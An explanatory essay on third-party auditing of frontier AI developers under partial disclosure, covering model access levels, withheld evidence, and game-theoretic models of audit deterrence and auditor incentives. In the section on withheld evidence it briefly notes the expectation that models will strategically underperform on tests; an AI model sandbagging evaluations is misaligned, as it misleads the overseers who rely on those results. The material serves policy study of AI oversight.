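# Third-party auditing of AI systems when full risk disclosure is impossible

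## What a third-party AI audit is, and why disclosure stays partial

In a third-party AI audit, a body independent of an AI developer (the auditee) examines the developer's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. The standard may be a law, an industry norm, or the developer's own safety framework, which is its policy on which dangers to test its models for and how to respond to them. Independent audits have long been routine in finance, aviation and food production, but they are new in AI. The public sees only some of the evidence about an AI system's risks, and no disclosure rule could show it everything, so an auditor examines part of the hidden evidence in confidence and publishes a conclusion. Whether outsiders can rely on that conclusion depends on what the auditor could see and on what the developer and the auditor each stand to lose by being dishonest.

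Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the idea in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper with 59 authors from companies, universities and research institutes. They granted that developers have good reasons to keep commercial secrets, personal information and easily misused systems out of public view, but warned that the same reasons can tempt a company to evade scrutiny. They proposed giving auditors privileged, secured access, but had no auditing method yet and recommended only a task force on how to conduct and fund audits. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) wrote that an auditor with restricted information could testify that a company's claim is true, or release the information in anonymised or aggregated form.

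By January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had developed the suggestion into a detailed design. It proposed company-wide audits of frontier developers, defined as those whose models are within about a year of the most capable. A four-level scale would show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Some of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which test AI models or certify products, so part of the case for auditing comes from people who might carry out the audits.

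### Audits, evaluations, certificates and inspections

Audits conventionally come in three types, as in ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026). In a first-party audit, an organisation examines itself. In a second-party audit, a customer or another interested outsider examines an organisation it deals with, as when a bank checks a software supplier. In a third-party audit, someone other than the organisation or its customer examines it. According to *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025), outsiders put little trust in internal audits of AI, partly because companies rarely release the results.

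Independence comes in degrees. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Assessing AI* (2025) ties it to who controls which systems the assessor examines, which questions the assessor may ask, and how much of the findings is disclosed. An outside firm that the developer hires, briefs and can silence is a third party mostly in name. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims and add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves much of that control with the companies.

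An audit also differs from an evaluation, which measures some property of a model. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, defines a third-party evaluation as an outside organisation's assessment of a model's capabilities, safety properties or security, with no mention of a standard. A tester who finds that a model completes 30 out of 100 hacking exercises has done an evaluation. If the developer had promised to hold back any model that completes more than 20, an outsider who checks both the score and whether the developer kept its promise is doing an audit. An audit can also cover things that testing a model can't show, such as who can copy the model or whether safety staff can stop a release.

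Certification is a formal statement that an auditee meets a standard. An audit provides the basis for certification, but it can also end in a list of failures and no certificate. Under the EU's AI Act, member states designate independent organisations, called "notified bodies", to examine the documentation and development procedures of certain high-risk systems and decide whether they comply.

Government inspectors enter under legal powers that a company cannot lawfully refuse, whereas a private auditor usually gets access by contract. The two categories overlap. ISO lists statutory audits as third-party audits, and Brundage and colleagues in 2020 described possible audits by an independent body with government-backed power to punish, by several agencies within a government, or by private experts. They also counted internal audits with published results as auditing, though not as third-party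 auditing.

### What an auditor can see of a model

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access to a model into black-box, grey-box and white-box. To see the difference, suppose an evaluator gives a model a multiple-choice question to test whether it could help someone grow a dangerous virus.

- With **black-box** access the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. The model returns a wrong letter or a refusal, and the evaluator cannot easily tell missing knowledge from knowledge that safety training keeps out of the answer.
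- With **grey-box** access the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probability that the model assigned to each letter. If the right answer got 45 per cent and a wrong one 48, the model came close, and the letter alone would have hidden it.
- With **white-box** access the evaluator can use everything, including the weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's behaviour. The evaluator can then train the model a little further, until the refusals stop, and ask again.

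Papers differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, a "chain of thought", before they answer. Charnock and colleagues say black-box access can include seeing this text, while Brundage and colleagues (2026) count it as grey-box. An audit report that uses a term like "grey-box access" therefore needs to define it.

Evaluators also need more than the model itself. Charnock and colleagues treat information about the model (its training data, the developer's own test results, the safeguards) as a separate matter, and time as another. Deep access is of little use to an evaluator who has no time to use it. In 2025, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

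### Evidence that developers withhold, and risks that nobody knows

The public record is incomplete for two quite different reasons: developers withhold some of the evidence, and some of it does not exist.

Trade secrets, including a model's design and the company's choices in training it, are the most familiar kind of withheld information. Even limited access can expose them. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that an outsider can infer details of a model's size and architecture from the probabilities it returns. Companies also withhold personal data, which appears in training sets and users' conversations. They withhold descriptions of their security systems, and of weak points in the filters that block dangerous requests, because these would be useful to a thief.

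Some findings about risk contain instructions for causing harm. A developer that tests whether its model can help build a biological weapon cannot safely publish the transcripts in which the model helped. Brundage and colleagues (2026) note that companies already hold back details of the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios they plan against.

Other risks are missing from the record because the developer does not know about them. A company can test only for abilities its staff have thought of, and the newest models are the least understood. Customers find uses that nobody planned for. The product also keeps changing after release as the company adjusts the model, engineers alter the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues (2026) warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They also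 expect models to become more likely to strategically underperform on tests, which would make even an honest record of the results misleading.

When a company withholds evidence, an auditor can read the documents under a confidentiality agreement, compare them with the company's public statements and report any mismatch. Unknown risks have no such documents, so the auditor has to produce new evidence by testing the model in ways the developer did not. The 2020 paper recommended that developers look for "unknown unknowns" with red teams, groups of people who act as attackers, and outside testers can do the same. Brundage and colleagues (2026) report that the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have found safety problems in pre-release tests that developers then fixed. Those cases are evidence that new testing finds problems, but they don't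 indicate how many it misses. A test that finds nothing is weak reassurance if the tester had little access or little time.

Disclosure rules face the same limit. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues object in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that such rules may demand information nobody can collect. A company that must disclose only what it knows can also benefit from not looking. An audit can help somewhat if the standard requires particular tests, because the auditor can then report any that the company didn't run.

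### Three relations of trust

An audit can substitute for disclosure only if the public trusts the auditor, the auditor can check the developer, and the developer trusts the auditor with its secrets.

Avin and colleagues say the public can trust audits only if auditors have strong incentives to report accurately and a failed audit has real consequences. Guha and colleagues are less hopeful, describing both the independence of outside auditors and the accuracy of their work as notoriously difficult to trust.

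An auditor's ability to check a developer depends partly on access, but genuine documents are not enough if the company has left others out. The auditor also has to confirm that the company has revealed every relevant system, training run and decision process, which Brundage and colleagues (2026) call the completeness problem. On their assurance scale, only audits at the top level can rule out serious deception, and they concede that such audits are not yet feasible. At lower levels, the auditor relies to some extent on the company's word.

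Developers have reason to be nervous about audits, because an auditor who can retrain a model and study its filters has the access an attacker would want. An auditor who works for several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues list safeguards that other industries use, including non-disclosure agreements, accounts that expire automatically, on-site reading rooms and escorts. They add "structured access", an interface that lets an evaluator run deep analyses without holding a copy of the weights. They think such measures can probably contain the risk, though some newer privacy-preserving tools are still too slow and cumbersome for reliable use at scale.

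Secrecy matters to the auditor too, because a developer that obtains the test questions can train its model to pass. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls it a "privacy problem" when either side needs information that the other wants to keep private.

Measures that help one of these relations can damage another. A reading room where copying is banned reassures the developer but slows the auditor down. Letting the developer edit the published report better protects its secrets but gives readers a new reason to doubt what remains.

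### A conclusion without its evidence

Suppose a developer claims that only twenty employees can copy the weights of its best model. An auditor studies the access logs, interviews staff, and publishes one sentence saying that the claim was accurate on 1 March. Readers never see the logs, so they have to believe that the logs were genuine and complete, that the auditor understood them and reported what they showed, and that nobody has widened access since. They also have to notice that the sentence doesn't cover other risks, such as theft by an outsider. Accountants call it an "expectations gap" when the public believes that an audit guarantees more than the auditor set out to check.

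Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls this processing of private evidence into public conclusions "evidence-laundering", a term he means neutrally and expects to replace. In a post on the forum LessWrong, he applies it to conclusions that rely on facts the report does not state. When an auditor reports a specific fact, such as the date and result of a test, readers only have to trust that the auditor is not lying. If the auditor instead concludes from private facts that things look fine, readers must also trust a judgement they cannot retrace.

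The hidden material may belong to the company or to the assessors. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report, and Shlegeris classes that review as a public conclusion based on company secrets. In tests for dangerous capabilities, he finds that the assessors withhold material. He also thinks that generating facts and weighing evidence take different skills, and criticises *Frontier AI Auditing*, among other papers, for conflating them.

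### Publishing more instead

Developers could publish more so that readers have to take less on faith. Publication needs no trusted intermediary, and it allows scrutiny by critics whom no developer would have hired. Google DeepMind's safety reports on two Gemini 4 models concluded that severe harm was "highly unlikely". Alek Westover and Adam Kaufman, writing on Redwood Research's blog, dispute that the reports demonstrate a low risk of people losing control of the models. They would have had far less to argue with if they had seen only an auditor's one-line verdict. Brundage and colleagues (2026) themselves say that companies could and should publish more than they do.

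They reply that much of the important evidence is both legitimately confidential and hard to interpret without expertise. Published material also seldom gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or left out a bad result. Even a long document can leave these gaps. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist discusses reading a 120-page system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model's behaviour and risks. The writer's confidence in Anthropic's decision to release the model still rested partly on "unreported-or-under-reported dark matter", evidence the company had mentioned but not set out.

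People who rate companies from public information alone face a related problem. Shlegeris gives the example of the rating site AI Lab Watch, which at first marked Google down on security because the company had disclosed little. Some Google DeepMind staff found the ratings less credible as a result. If the site had used its best guess instead, any company with worse security than outsiders assumed would have gained by staying silent.

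Publication is most justified when evidence is safe to release, because readers then don't have to rely on the auditor's honesty. Auditing is for evidence that can't be safely released. It works better alongside publication than in place of it, because public claims give the auditor something to check, and the auditor can confirm that a company redacted only what it had good reason to hide. Brundage and colleagues (2026) expect companies to withhold more evidence over time, since they may use their most dangerous systems only in-house and may publish less about safeguards as criminals learn to exploit what they read.

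Several kinds of evidence bear on whether audits keep developers and auditors honest. Game theorists calculate when the threat of a check would deter a self-interested company. Economists have run field experiments on auditors in other industries, and AI researchers have measured in the laboratory what auditors can detect. Cryptographers have demonstrated ways to verify some claims without revealing the data behind them. Other evidence comes from reports of the first audits of AI companies, the record of existing audit laws, and surveys of the public, experts and auditors. Each kind addresses only part of the problem. For example, a calculation can show that a penalty is large enough to deter a violation, but not that a real auditor would notice one.

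## Game theory: when the threat of an audit deters a developer

Auditors would be unnecessary if developers with good safety evidence published it and customers could infer that the silent ones were less safe. A well-known argument in economics says this should happen. Suppose a developer knows how safe its model is, on a scale from 0 to 100, and can either publish unforgeable proof of its score or say nothing. Customers know that all scores are equally common, and they pay more for a model they think is safer. If all developers kept quiet, customers would guess 50 for each of them, so every developer above 50 would do better by publishing. Customers would then guess 25 for the silent ones, so those above 25 would publish too. This would continue until only a developer with a score of 0 had nothing to gain by publishing. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument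 in 1981, and economists call the result "unravelling".

The argument needs customers who respond to every small difference in safety. Titova and Zhang (2025) point out in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* that disclosure can be incomplete when the audience only chooses between yes and no. Suppose a government allows a release if it expects the developer's score to be at least 60. All developers scoring 20 or more could issue the same true statement, "our score is at least 20". Their average is 60, so the government approves them all, and a developer that scored 90 gains nothing by being more precise.

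Some developers also stay silent when publishing would hurt them. If legal review or the loss of secrets to rivals hurts a developer as much as losing 10 points, developers scoring below 20 don't publish, and customers assume they score 10. A developer scoring 20 would end up with the equivalent of 10 whether it published or not. Disclosure can also harm other people. If companies reported how much computing power they devote to internal AI research, competitors who noticed a sudden increase might start to race, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026).

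A further obstacle, described by the accounting scholar Ronald Dye in 1985, is that the sender may have no evidence to disclose. Customers then can't tell a developer that is hiding a bad result from one that never ran the test. Suppose a quarter of developers have no score, and customers know this. A developer that does have a score will hide anything below about 33. Half of the silent developers then have no score, and their models average 50. The other half are hiding scores that average about 17. Customers therefore guess about 33 for any silent developer, so no developer hiding a score would gain by publishing it. When fewer developers lack a score, fewer can hide. If only 4 per cent lack one, the cut-off drops to about 17.

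In practice, AI developers have not all moved towards full disclosure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the frameworks on how transparent they are about evaluation results, and scores ranged from 0 to 77 per cent. Anthropic scored 77, OpenAI and Microsoft 64 each, and Google DeepMind, which made no commitment to share results publicly, 43. The grades cover written promises, and a company can publish more or less than it promised, so they are only indirect evidence of what companies withhold.

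An outside assessment can make a developer's silence more informative, because the developer can no longer claim to have no evidence. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer over a long period, discusses an agreement that lets the developer block publication of the findings but requires it to disclose the engagement's purpose and dates. If the developer blocked publication, readers would still know that findings exist and could draw their own conclusions. This fails if readers take the developer's participation as a sign that its practices are adequate, a risk the paper also raises.

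### When complying costs less than cheating

If silence does not expose bad practice, a regulator can threaten a penalty. The economist Gary Becker proposed in 1968 that a rational offender weighs the gain from a violation against the chance of getting caught and the severity of the punishment. For an AI developer, let *k* be what it saves by cutting a corner, *q* the chance of an audit, *d* the catch rate (the chance that an audit finds the violation) and *P* the penalty, including lost business and reputation as well as fines. A developer that violates gains *k* and expects to lose *q·d·P*, so it complies if

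*q·d·P > k*

Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping required safety tests, the chance of an audit is 0.5, and an audit catches the violation with probability 0.8. The chance of being caught is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so the penalty must exceed $10 million / 0.4 = $25 million to deter the developer.

Detection and punishment can replace each other in this formula. A regulator could audit half as often and punish twice as hard, with the same effect on a developer that only cares about its expected losses. Taken to the extreme, that would mean almost no audits and ruinous penalties. One reason to avoid this is that auditors make mistakes. Let *f* be the chance that an audit accuses a developer that in fact complied. Complying now has an expected cost of *q·f·P*, and the condition becomes

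*q·(d − f)·P > k*

With *f* = 0.1, the required penalty rises from 25 to about 28.6, and an honest developer expects to lose about 1.4 to false accusations. As *f* approaches *d*, the required penalty grows without limit, because a penalty imposed equally often on honest and dishonest developers gives them no reason to comply.

*Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) derives a similar threshold for an organisation that audits people who try to game its scoring rules. If the organisation bears none of the harm from false accusations, its audit rate falls towards zero while its penalty grows without bound. The paper rules this out by assuming a maximum penalty.

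Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) work through an example with real statutory fines in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. Under India's data protection act, a company that fails to safeguard personal data faces a fine of up to 250 crore rupees (a crore is ten million). They assume that proper safeguards cost 10 crore a year, that a scandal costs a further 100 crore in reputation, and that the chance of a breach that the regulator detects and punishes is 15 per cent. The expected loss is then 52.5 crore, about five times the cost of complying, and it would still exceed that cost if the chance were only 3 per cent. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect violations matters more than the size of the fine. Their parameters are illustrative, and the conclusion depends on assuming that the regulator imposes the maximum fine.

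The 15 per cent figure also includes the chance that a breach happens at all, so a company with careless safeguards never pays if it is lucky enough to avoid one. An audit can find those safeguards before anyone exploits them, which makes a large difference when the harm is rare and severe.

### The paradox of penalties

So far the audit rate has been fixed, but auditors have costs and incentives too. The political scientist George Tsebelis made this point about police and offenders, using what is now the standard inspection game. He used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for the mistake of treating an opponent who reacts to you as a fixed risk, like the weather.

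In the AI version, the developer chooses whether to violate and the auditor chooses whether to audit, and neither sees the other's choice in advance. Keep the earlier numbers (a saving of 10, a catch rate of 0.8, a penalty of 25, no false alarms) and suppose that an audit costs the auditor 1 and earns a reward of 5 for each violation caught. A developer that is sure of an audit complies, because the expected penalty of 20 exceeds the saving of 10. But an auditor who is sure of compliance won't spend 1 on an audit that will find nothing. Without audits the developer violates, and then auditing is profitable again. The only stable outcome is one in which both sides act unpredictably, at rates that leave the other with nothing to gain by changing:

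- The auditor breaks even when the chance of a violation, times 0.8, times 5, equals the audit cost of 1. This gives violations 25 per cent of the time.
- The developer breaks even when the chance of an audit, times 0.8, times 25, equals the saving of 10. This gives audits 50 per cent of the time.

If the penalty doubles to 50, the developer breaks even at an audit rate of 25 per cent, so audits halve. The auditor's costs and rewards don't change, so violations stay at 25 per cent. If the heavier penalty pushed violations below that level, audits would lose money, the auditor would do fewer of them, and violating would become profitable again. This is Tsebelis's paradox of penalties. Each side's incentives change only the other side's behaviour. *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015) calls this the "strategic incentive effect".

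| Change to the example | Audits | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None (penalty 25) | 50% | 25% |
| Penalty doubled to 50 | 25% | 25% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.5 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Auditor's reward doubled to 10 | 50% | 12.5% |
| Catch rate raised from 0.8 to 1 | 40% | 20% |

On this model, a regulator that wants fewer violations should make audits cheaper, more accurate or better rewarded. But raising a very low penalty does help, because a developer facing a penalty below 12.5 will violate even when it is certain of an audit. The result also depends on the auditor's reward staying at 5 whatever the penalty. If the auditor kept a fifth of each penalty, doubling the penalty would double the reward and cut violations to 12.5 per cent, though this would also tempt a dishonest auditor to invent violations.

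The same game arises between AI models. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trained one model to write code and another to decide when to check it. In the basic version of the game, stronger penalties deter bad answers but also weaken the incentive to check. A third program kept adjusting both models' rewards during training, which reduced hallucinations (plausible but wrong code) by up to 52 per cent. This is some evidence that adjusting both sides' rewards works better than leaving them fixed, but nobody can revise the pay of real companies and auditors thousands of times in quick succession.

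Paying auditors for violations caught has a further problem when the government that hires them can't see how hard they work. A report of no violations can mean that frequent checks deterred everyone, or that nobody checked. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* analyses an authority that sees only how many offenders its agent detects. When several levels of monitoring produce the same count, the authority can get the agent to carry out only the lowest of them, and raising the expected punishment can then reduce deterrence. The result reverses if the agent has a strong personal wish to curb crime, because such an agent will accept only intensive monitoring.

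### Committing to an audit rate

An auditor avoids the paradox if it can commit to an audit rate before the developer chooses whether to comply. With a penalty of 25, it announces a rate slightly above 50 per cent, and the developer does best by always complying. With a penalty of 50, a rate slightly above 25 per cent is enough. The higher penalty still reduces the number of audits, but with commitment the violation rate is zero instead of 25 per cent.

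The promise is hard to keep. When every developer complies, each audit costs 1 and finds nothing, so an auditor free to change its mind would stop. Something outside the auditor's control has to hold it to the plan, such as a statute that sets the schedule, a budget that it can spend only on audits, or a public lottery that picks the companies. India's data protection rules, for example, require an annual independent audit of companies that the government designates as significant holders of data, as Darapaneni and colleagues note. A rule like this ensures that the audit takes place, but the auditor can still save money by looking less carefully, which lowers the catch rate.

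Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, prove a more general version for an agency that pays benefits and can't check every claim. One of their examples is a US welfare programme that only accepts people with less than $2,000 in assets. The agency commits in advance to an audit probability for each kind of claim. Claimants then respond rationally, and if several responses are rational, the model assumes they choose the one that is worst for the agency. Under these conditions, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only benefit the agency and social welfare. Under some further assumptions, the agency also gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets its audit rates. The result about waiting may not carry over to frontier AI, because the model assumes so many claimants that no single one affects the totals, and only a few companies build frontier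 AI.

### Laboratory tests with human players

Many field studies have not found that higher punishment means less crime. Rauhut (2009) suggested in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* that the inspection game could explain this, because inspectors may check less as punishments rise. Rauhut and Junker (2009) then tested the idea in two laboratory experiments, reported in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*.

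In two experiments at the University of Leipzig, 196 people first earned money by answering quiz questions. For 30 rounds, half of the players could then steal from one another, and each of the others could pay to inspect one possible thief. A theft gained the thief 5 points. An inspection cost 5 points and earned 10 if it uncovered a theft. The penalty for being caught was 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the rest, and the order differed between the two experiments so that practice or boredom could not explain the result. For these values, the theory predicts thefts half of the time under both penalties, while inspections fall from 83 to 20 per cent as the penalty rises.

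Inspections did fall under the higher penalty, but by less than the theory predicts and too little to cancel the deterrent. Thefts also fell, and the statistical estimates suggest that the penalty affected theft more strongly than inspection. Rauhut and Junker compared the results with computer simulations and concluded that punishment works because people are imperfect at this kind of strategic reasoning.

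This supports the use of penalties in general, but it may apply less to AI audits. A frontier developer can pay people to estimate its chance of being audited, and an audit firm can work out whether an audit is worth its cost. These professionals may behave more as the theory predicts than laboratory players did.

*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) offers an explanation that doesn't require strategic reasoning. In its simulations, offenders and inspectors copy others who are doing better. The groups are finite, so chance eventually wipes out one of the two behaviours in each group. Crime was more likely to die out when penalties were either high or only slightly larger than the gain from the crime, and most likely to take over when penalties were in between. When inspectors were extremely rare, the size of the penalty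 stopped mattering. Crime then took over if it was uncommon at the start and died out if it was common, because inspecting is only worthwhile when there is enough crime to catch. One weakness is that nobody in the simulation tries a behaviour that has disappeared, whereas a real company can cut a corner that no competitor is cutting.

### Future trust and repeated audits

A developer that gets caught may lose customers and partners for years. Suppose trust is worth *v* to it in every future period, and that people stop trusting it permanently once an audit exposes a violation. Let *δ*, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the developer values 1 in the next period compared with 1 today. The future trust is then worth *δv + δ²v + δ³v* and so on, which adds up to *δv/(1 − δ)*. The threat of losing it is enough to deter a violation, without any fine, if

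*q·d·δ·v/(1 − δ) ≥ k*

With the earlier numbers, future trust has to be worth at least 25. For a patient developer with *δ* = 0.9, trust needs to be worth only about 2.8 per period to reach that total, but with *δ* = 0.5 it needs to be worth the full 25 per period. A company that is nearly bankrupt, or that expects the race for the best model to end soon, has a low *δ* and so has less to fear from losing trust. A fine can make up the shortfall. If *δ* is 0.9 and trust is worth 2 per period, future trust is worth 18, so the fine has to be slightly more than 7.

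The condition assumes that customers hear about the violation, care about it, never forgive it and have another supplier to go to. If they forgive after a year, or if every competitor is equally bad, the loss is much smaller. Darapaneni and colleagues assumed a single figure for reputation, 100 crore, which depends on all of these factors.

Repeated audits also give an auditor several chances to find the same fault. In another example from the book, an auditor examines 8 of a company's 20 controls (its security and safety procedures) and has a 0.8 chance of catching a fault in any control it examines. The chance of finding a given faulty control in one audit is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32. The chance of missing it three times in a row is 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.314, so three annual audits have about a 0.686 chance of finding it.

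Whether repeated chances of detection strengthen deterrence depends on how the developer profits from the fault. If it saved 10 once, by skipping a test before release, three chances of detection reduce the penalty needed to deter it from about 31 to about 15. If it saves 10 every year until it gets caught, the penalty needed stays at about 31, because the savings accumulate along with the risk of detection.

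The calculation also assumes that the auditor draws a new sample each year and that one miss does not make the next more likely. An auditor who returns to the same 8 controls will never find a fault in the other 12, and the chance of detection levels off at about 0.4 no matter how many years pass. If a testing method cannot detect a certain kind of fault, repeating it doesn't help. A developer may also replace an AI model within months, well before the three years are up.

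### Announced and unannounced audits

Announcing how much it will audit has a different effect for an auditor than announcing when. Commitment works because the auditor announces the rate. If the rate is secret, a developer acts on its own guess, and *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* points out that a guess below the true rate weakens deterrence. In the running example, a developer that faces a 50 per cent chance of an audit but believes it is 30 per cent will comply only if the penalty exceeds about 42, rather than the 25 that would apply if it knew the true rate.

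*Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) compares disclosed and undisclosed policies for auditing machine unlearning, which is the removal of the influence of a person's data from a trained model. The company chooses how thoroughly to remove that influence, and more thorough removal makes the model less accurate. The auditor chooses how many tests to run and fines the company if it fails any of them. Under the disclosed policy, the auditor announces the number of tests before the company decides, while under the undisclosed policy the company decides without knowing it.

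In this model, the auditor is provably always better off announcing its testing policy. But it values revenue from fines and low costs as well as compliance. If it gives enough weight to money, it will use the announcement to commit to fewer tests, and the company will respond by removing data less thoroughly. Otherwise, announcing does not weaken compliance. The choice between announcing and not announcing therefore depends partly on the auditor's priorities, and a regulator funded by fines may announce a policy that favors its budget over the people whose data is at stake.

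Lin and colleagues also report that, in simulations, disclosed auditing raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent compared with an older method in which the auditor ignores how the company will react. This figure does not measure the effect of disclosure alone. The simulations used a very small model, with 7,850 parameters, that recognises handwritten digits.

Their model leaves out dates and doesn't allow the company to behave well only while the auditor is watching. A real developer that knows when an auditor will arrive can switch its monitoring systems on for just that week. It is probably sensible to announce the rate but keep the date and the choice of what to examine secret. In the earlier example, the auditor would tell the company that it will examine 8 of the 20 controls but not which ones.

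### Where deterrence fails for catastrophic harm

These models mostly describe harms that a society can absorb occasionally. A violation rate of 25 per cent may be tolerable for late paperwork, but not for tests of whether a model helps people build biological weapons. For such tests, deterrence has to be close to perfect, and it can fail in several ways.

The law may cap the penalty too low. If *P* cannot exceed 12 and the catch rate is 0.8, the expected penalty is only 9.6 even when an audit is certain, which is less than the saving of 10. The saving can also be very large. If skipping a month of tests lets a developer beat a rival to market and earn an extra 1,000, the required penalty in the running example rises from 25 to 2,500. Deterrence also depends on what the developer expects to pay, rather than on the statutory maximum. According to a figure cited by Lin and colleagues, only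 1.3 per cent of investigations by EU data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine.

They also find diminishing returns to higher fines. In their simulations, compliance improved sharply as the fine rose from a low level, then levelled off once the fine was about twice the cost of a single inspection test. They see this as consistent with the caps on fines in European and Chinese data protection law. The argument is reasonable when the remaining violations do limited damage, but even a few could be unacceptable if they might lead to a catastrophe.

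A company also can't pay more than it has. Suppose that skipping a test saves 10 and has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a disaster, and that the law punishes the developer only if the disaster happens. The penalty then has to exceed 1,000 to deter the developer, but a company worth 500 can lose at most 500. An audit avoids much of this problem because it can catch the skipped test itself. In the running example a penalty of 25 is enough, however large the possible disaster, because the required penalty depends on the saving and the chance of detection. This is a strong argument for auditing safety practices instead of relying on liability after the fact. It is weaker for a company close to failure, which may be unable to pay even 25. A regulator that can block a release can stop such a company without collecting anything from it.

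Deterrence is harder still when audits rarely or never detect a fault. With a catch rate of 0.01 and a certain audit, a penalty must exceed 1,000 to outweigh a saving of 10, and with a catch rate of zero no penalty is large enough. More frequent audits don't help if the auditor's methods can't detect the problem. If the developer doesn't know about the fault either, it never chose to take the risk, so there is no decision for a penalty to influence. A penalty can still make the developer run the tests that a standard requires, but whether those tests would reveal the fault depends on the catch rate. Game theorists have to assume a value for that rate because only experiments can measure it.

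## Models in which auditors, regulators and users can also fail

The catch rate in those calculations is the chance that an audit finds a violation, but the auditor also has to report it. Suppose the auditor in the running example finds 80 per cent of violations but reports only half of those. The effective catch rate falls to 0.4, and the penalty needed to deter the developer doubles from $25 million to $50 million. A model therefore needs to explain why an auditor would report honestly and why whoever supervises the auditor would be diligent.

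### The auditor's own temptation

An auditor that depends on a developer for repeat business pays a price for bad news. Let *F* be the future fees it would lose by reporting a violation, *e* the chance that a false report comes to light, and *L* everything the auditor loses if it does. A false report saves *F* and costs *e·L* on average, so honesty pays if

*e·L > F*

If the client is worth $3 million in future fees and the chance of exposure is 0.2, the auditor's penalty must exceed $3 million / 0.2 = $15 million. Exposure would probably end the relationship with that client, so the lost fees would account for $3 million of the penalty. The other $12 million has to come from fines, damages and the loss of other clients.

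The penalty needed to keep the auditor honest depends on its other incentives. It falls from $15 million to $10 million if a reputation for toughness would win the auditor $1 million of new business, and rises to $20 million if the developer offers a $1 million consulting contract in return for a clean report. A small audit firm worth $5 million cannot lose $15 million, so the chance of exposure would have to exceed 0.6 to keep it honest. One way to raise that chance is a backcheck, a second, independent measurement of whatever the auditor reported on.

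Heavy penalties can also drive out honest auditors, because honestly missing a violation can look like hiding it. Suppose an honest auditor catches 60 per cent of violations and half of its clients have one. It then misses a violation in 20 per cent of its audits. If a fifth of these misses come to light and each of those costs the auditor $15 million, it expects to lose $600,000 per audit. It would have to charge for that risk or leave the market, unless the penalty depends on evidence that it lied or was negligent.

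### Populations that copy what pays

The condition assumes that auditors know *e* and *L*, which is doubtful in a new industry. In evolutionary game theory, players imitate each other instead of calculating what to do, as in Ishikawa and Fontanari's simulations of offenders and inspectors. Each population, such as auditors or AI companies, starts with a mix of strategies. Its members interact and earn payoffs. Occasionally, one member compares its payoff with a peer's and is likely to copy the peer's strategy if that payoff is higher. In most versions, members also sometimes try a strategy at random. The modeller then works out which mix persists, or how much time the population spends in each state. A strategy can persist because it gives high payoffs to those who adopt it, even if it is bad for everyone else.

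### Paying auditors for vigilance

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Both eyes open*, use this method to ask how a government should pay auditors when it can't tell good ones from bad ones. Their model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. The companies race in pairs to bring a new capability to market. A company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster that wipes out its winnings, and it has to slow down if an auditor catches it. A thorough auditor catches 60 per cent of unsafe companies but loses 1 unit per company it audits, because good tools and staff are expensive. A cheap auditor catches none and breaks even.

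The auditor moves first, and companies see how thorough it is before they act. Economists call this a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game. A company can be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the auditor is thorough.

The government could pay each auditor a flat fee. It could instead pay a bounty for each unsafe company caught. Bova and colleagues recommend a third scheme, a "vigilant incentive", which goes to every auditor but which the government takes back if it discovers that the auditor missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, the model's payoffs work out as follows, with the thorough auditor's profit before the cheap one's:

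| Companies are | Flat fee | Bounty | Vigilance payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | 0.2 / 1.2 | −0.28 / 0 | −0.57 / 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough auditor | 0.2 / 1.2 | −1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0 |

Thorough work beats cheap work only in the bottom-right cell. There, a thorough auditor deters the violation and keeps its payment, while a cheap one lets the violation happen and loses the payment. Under a bounty, a thorough auditor that deters the violation has nothing to catch, so it earns no bounty. Bova and colleagues find that spending more on bounties doesn't help, and that turning even a fifth of the vigilance payments into bounties destabilises the system.

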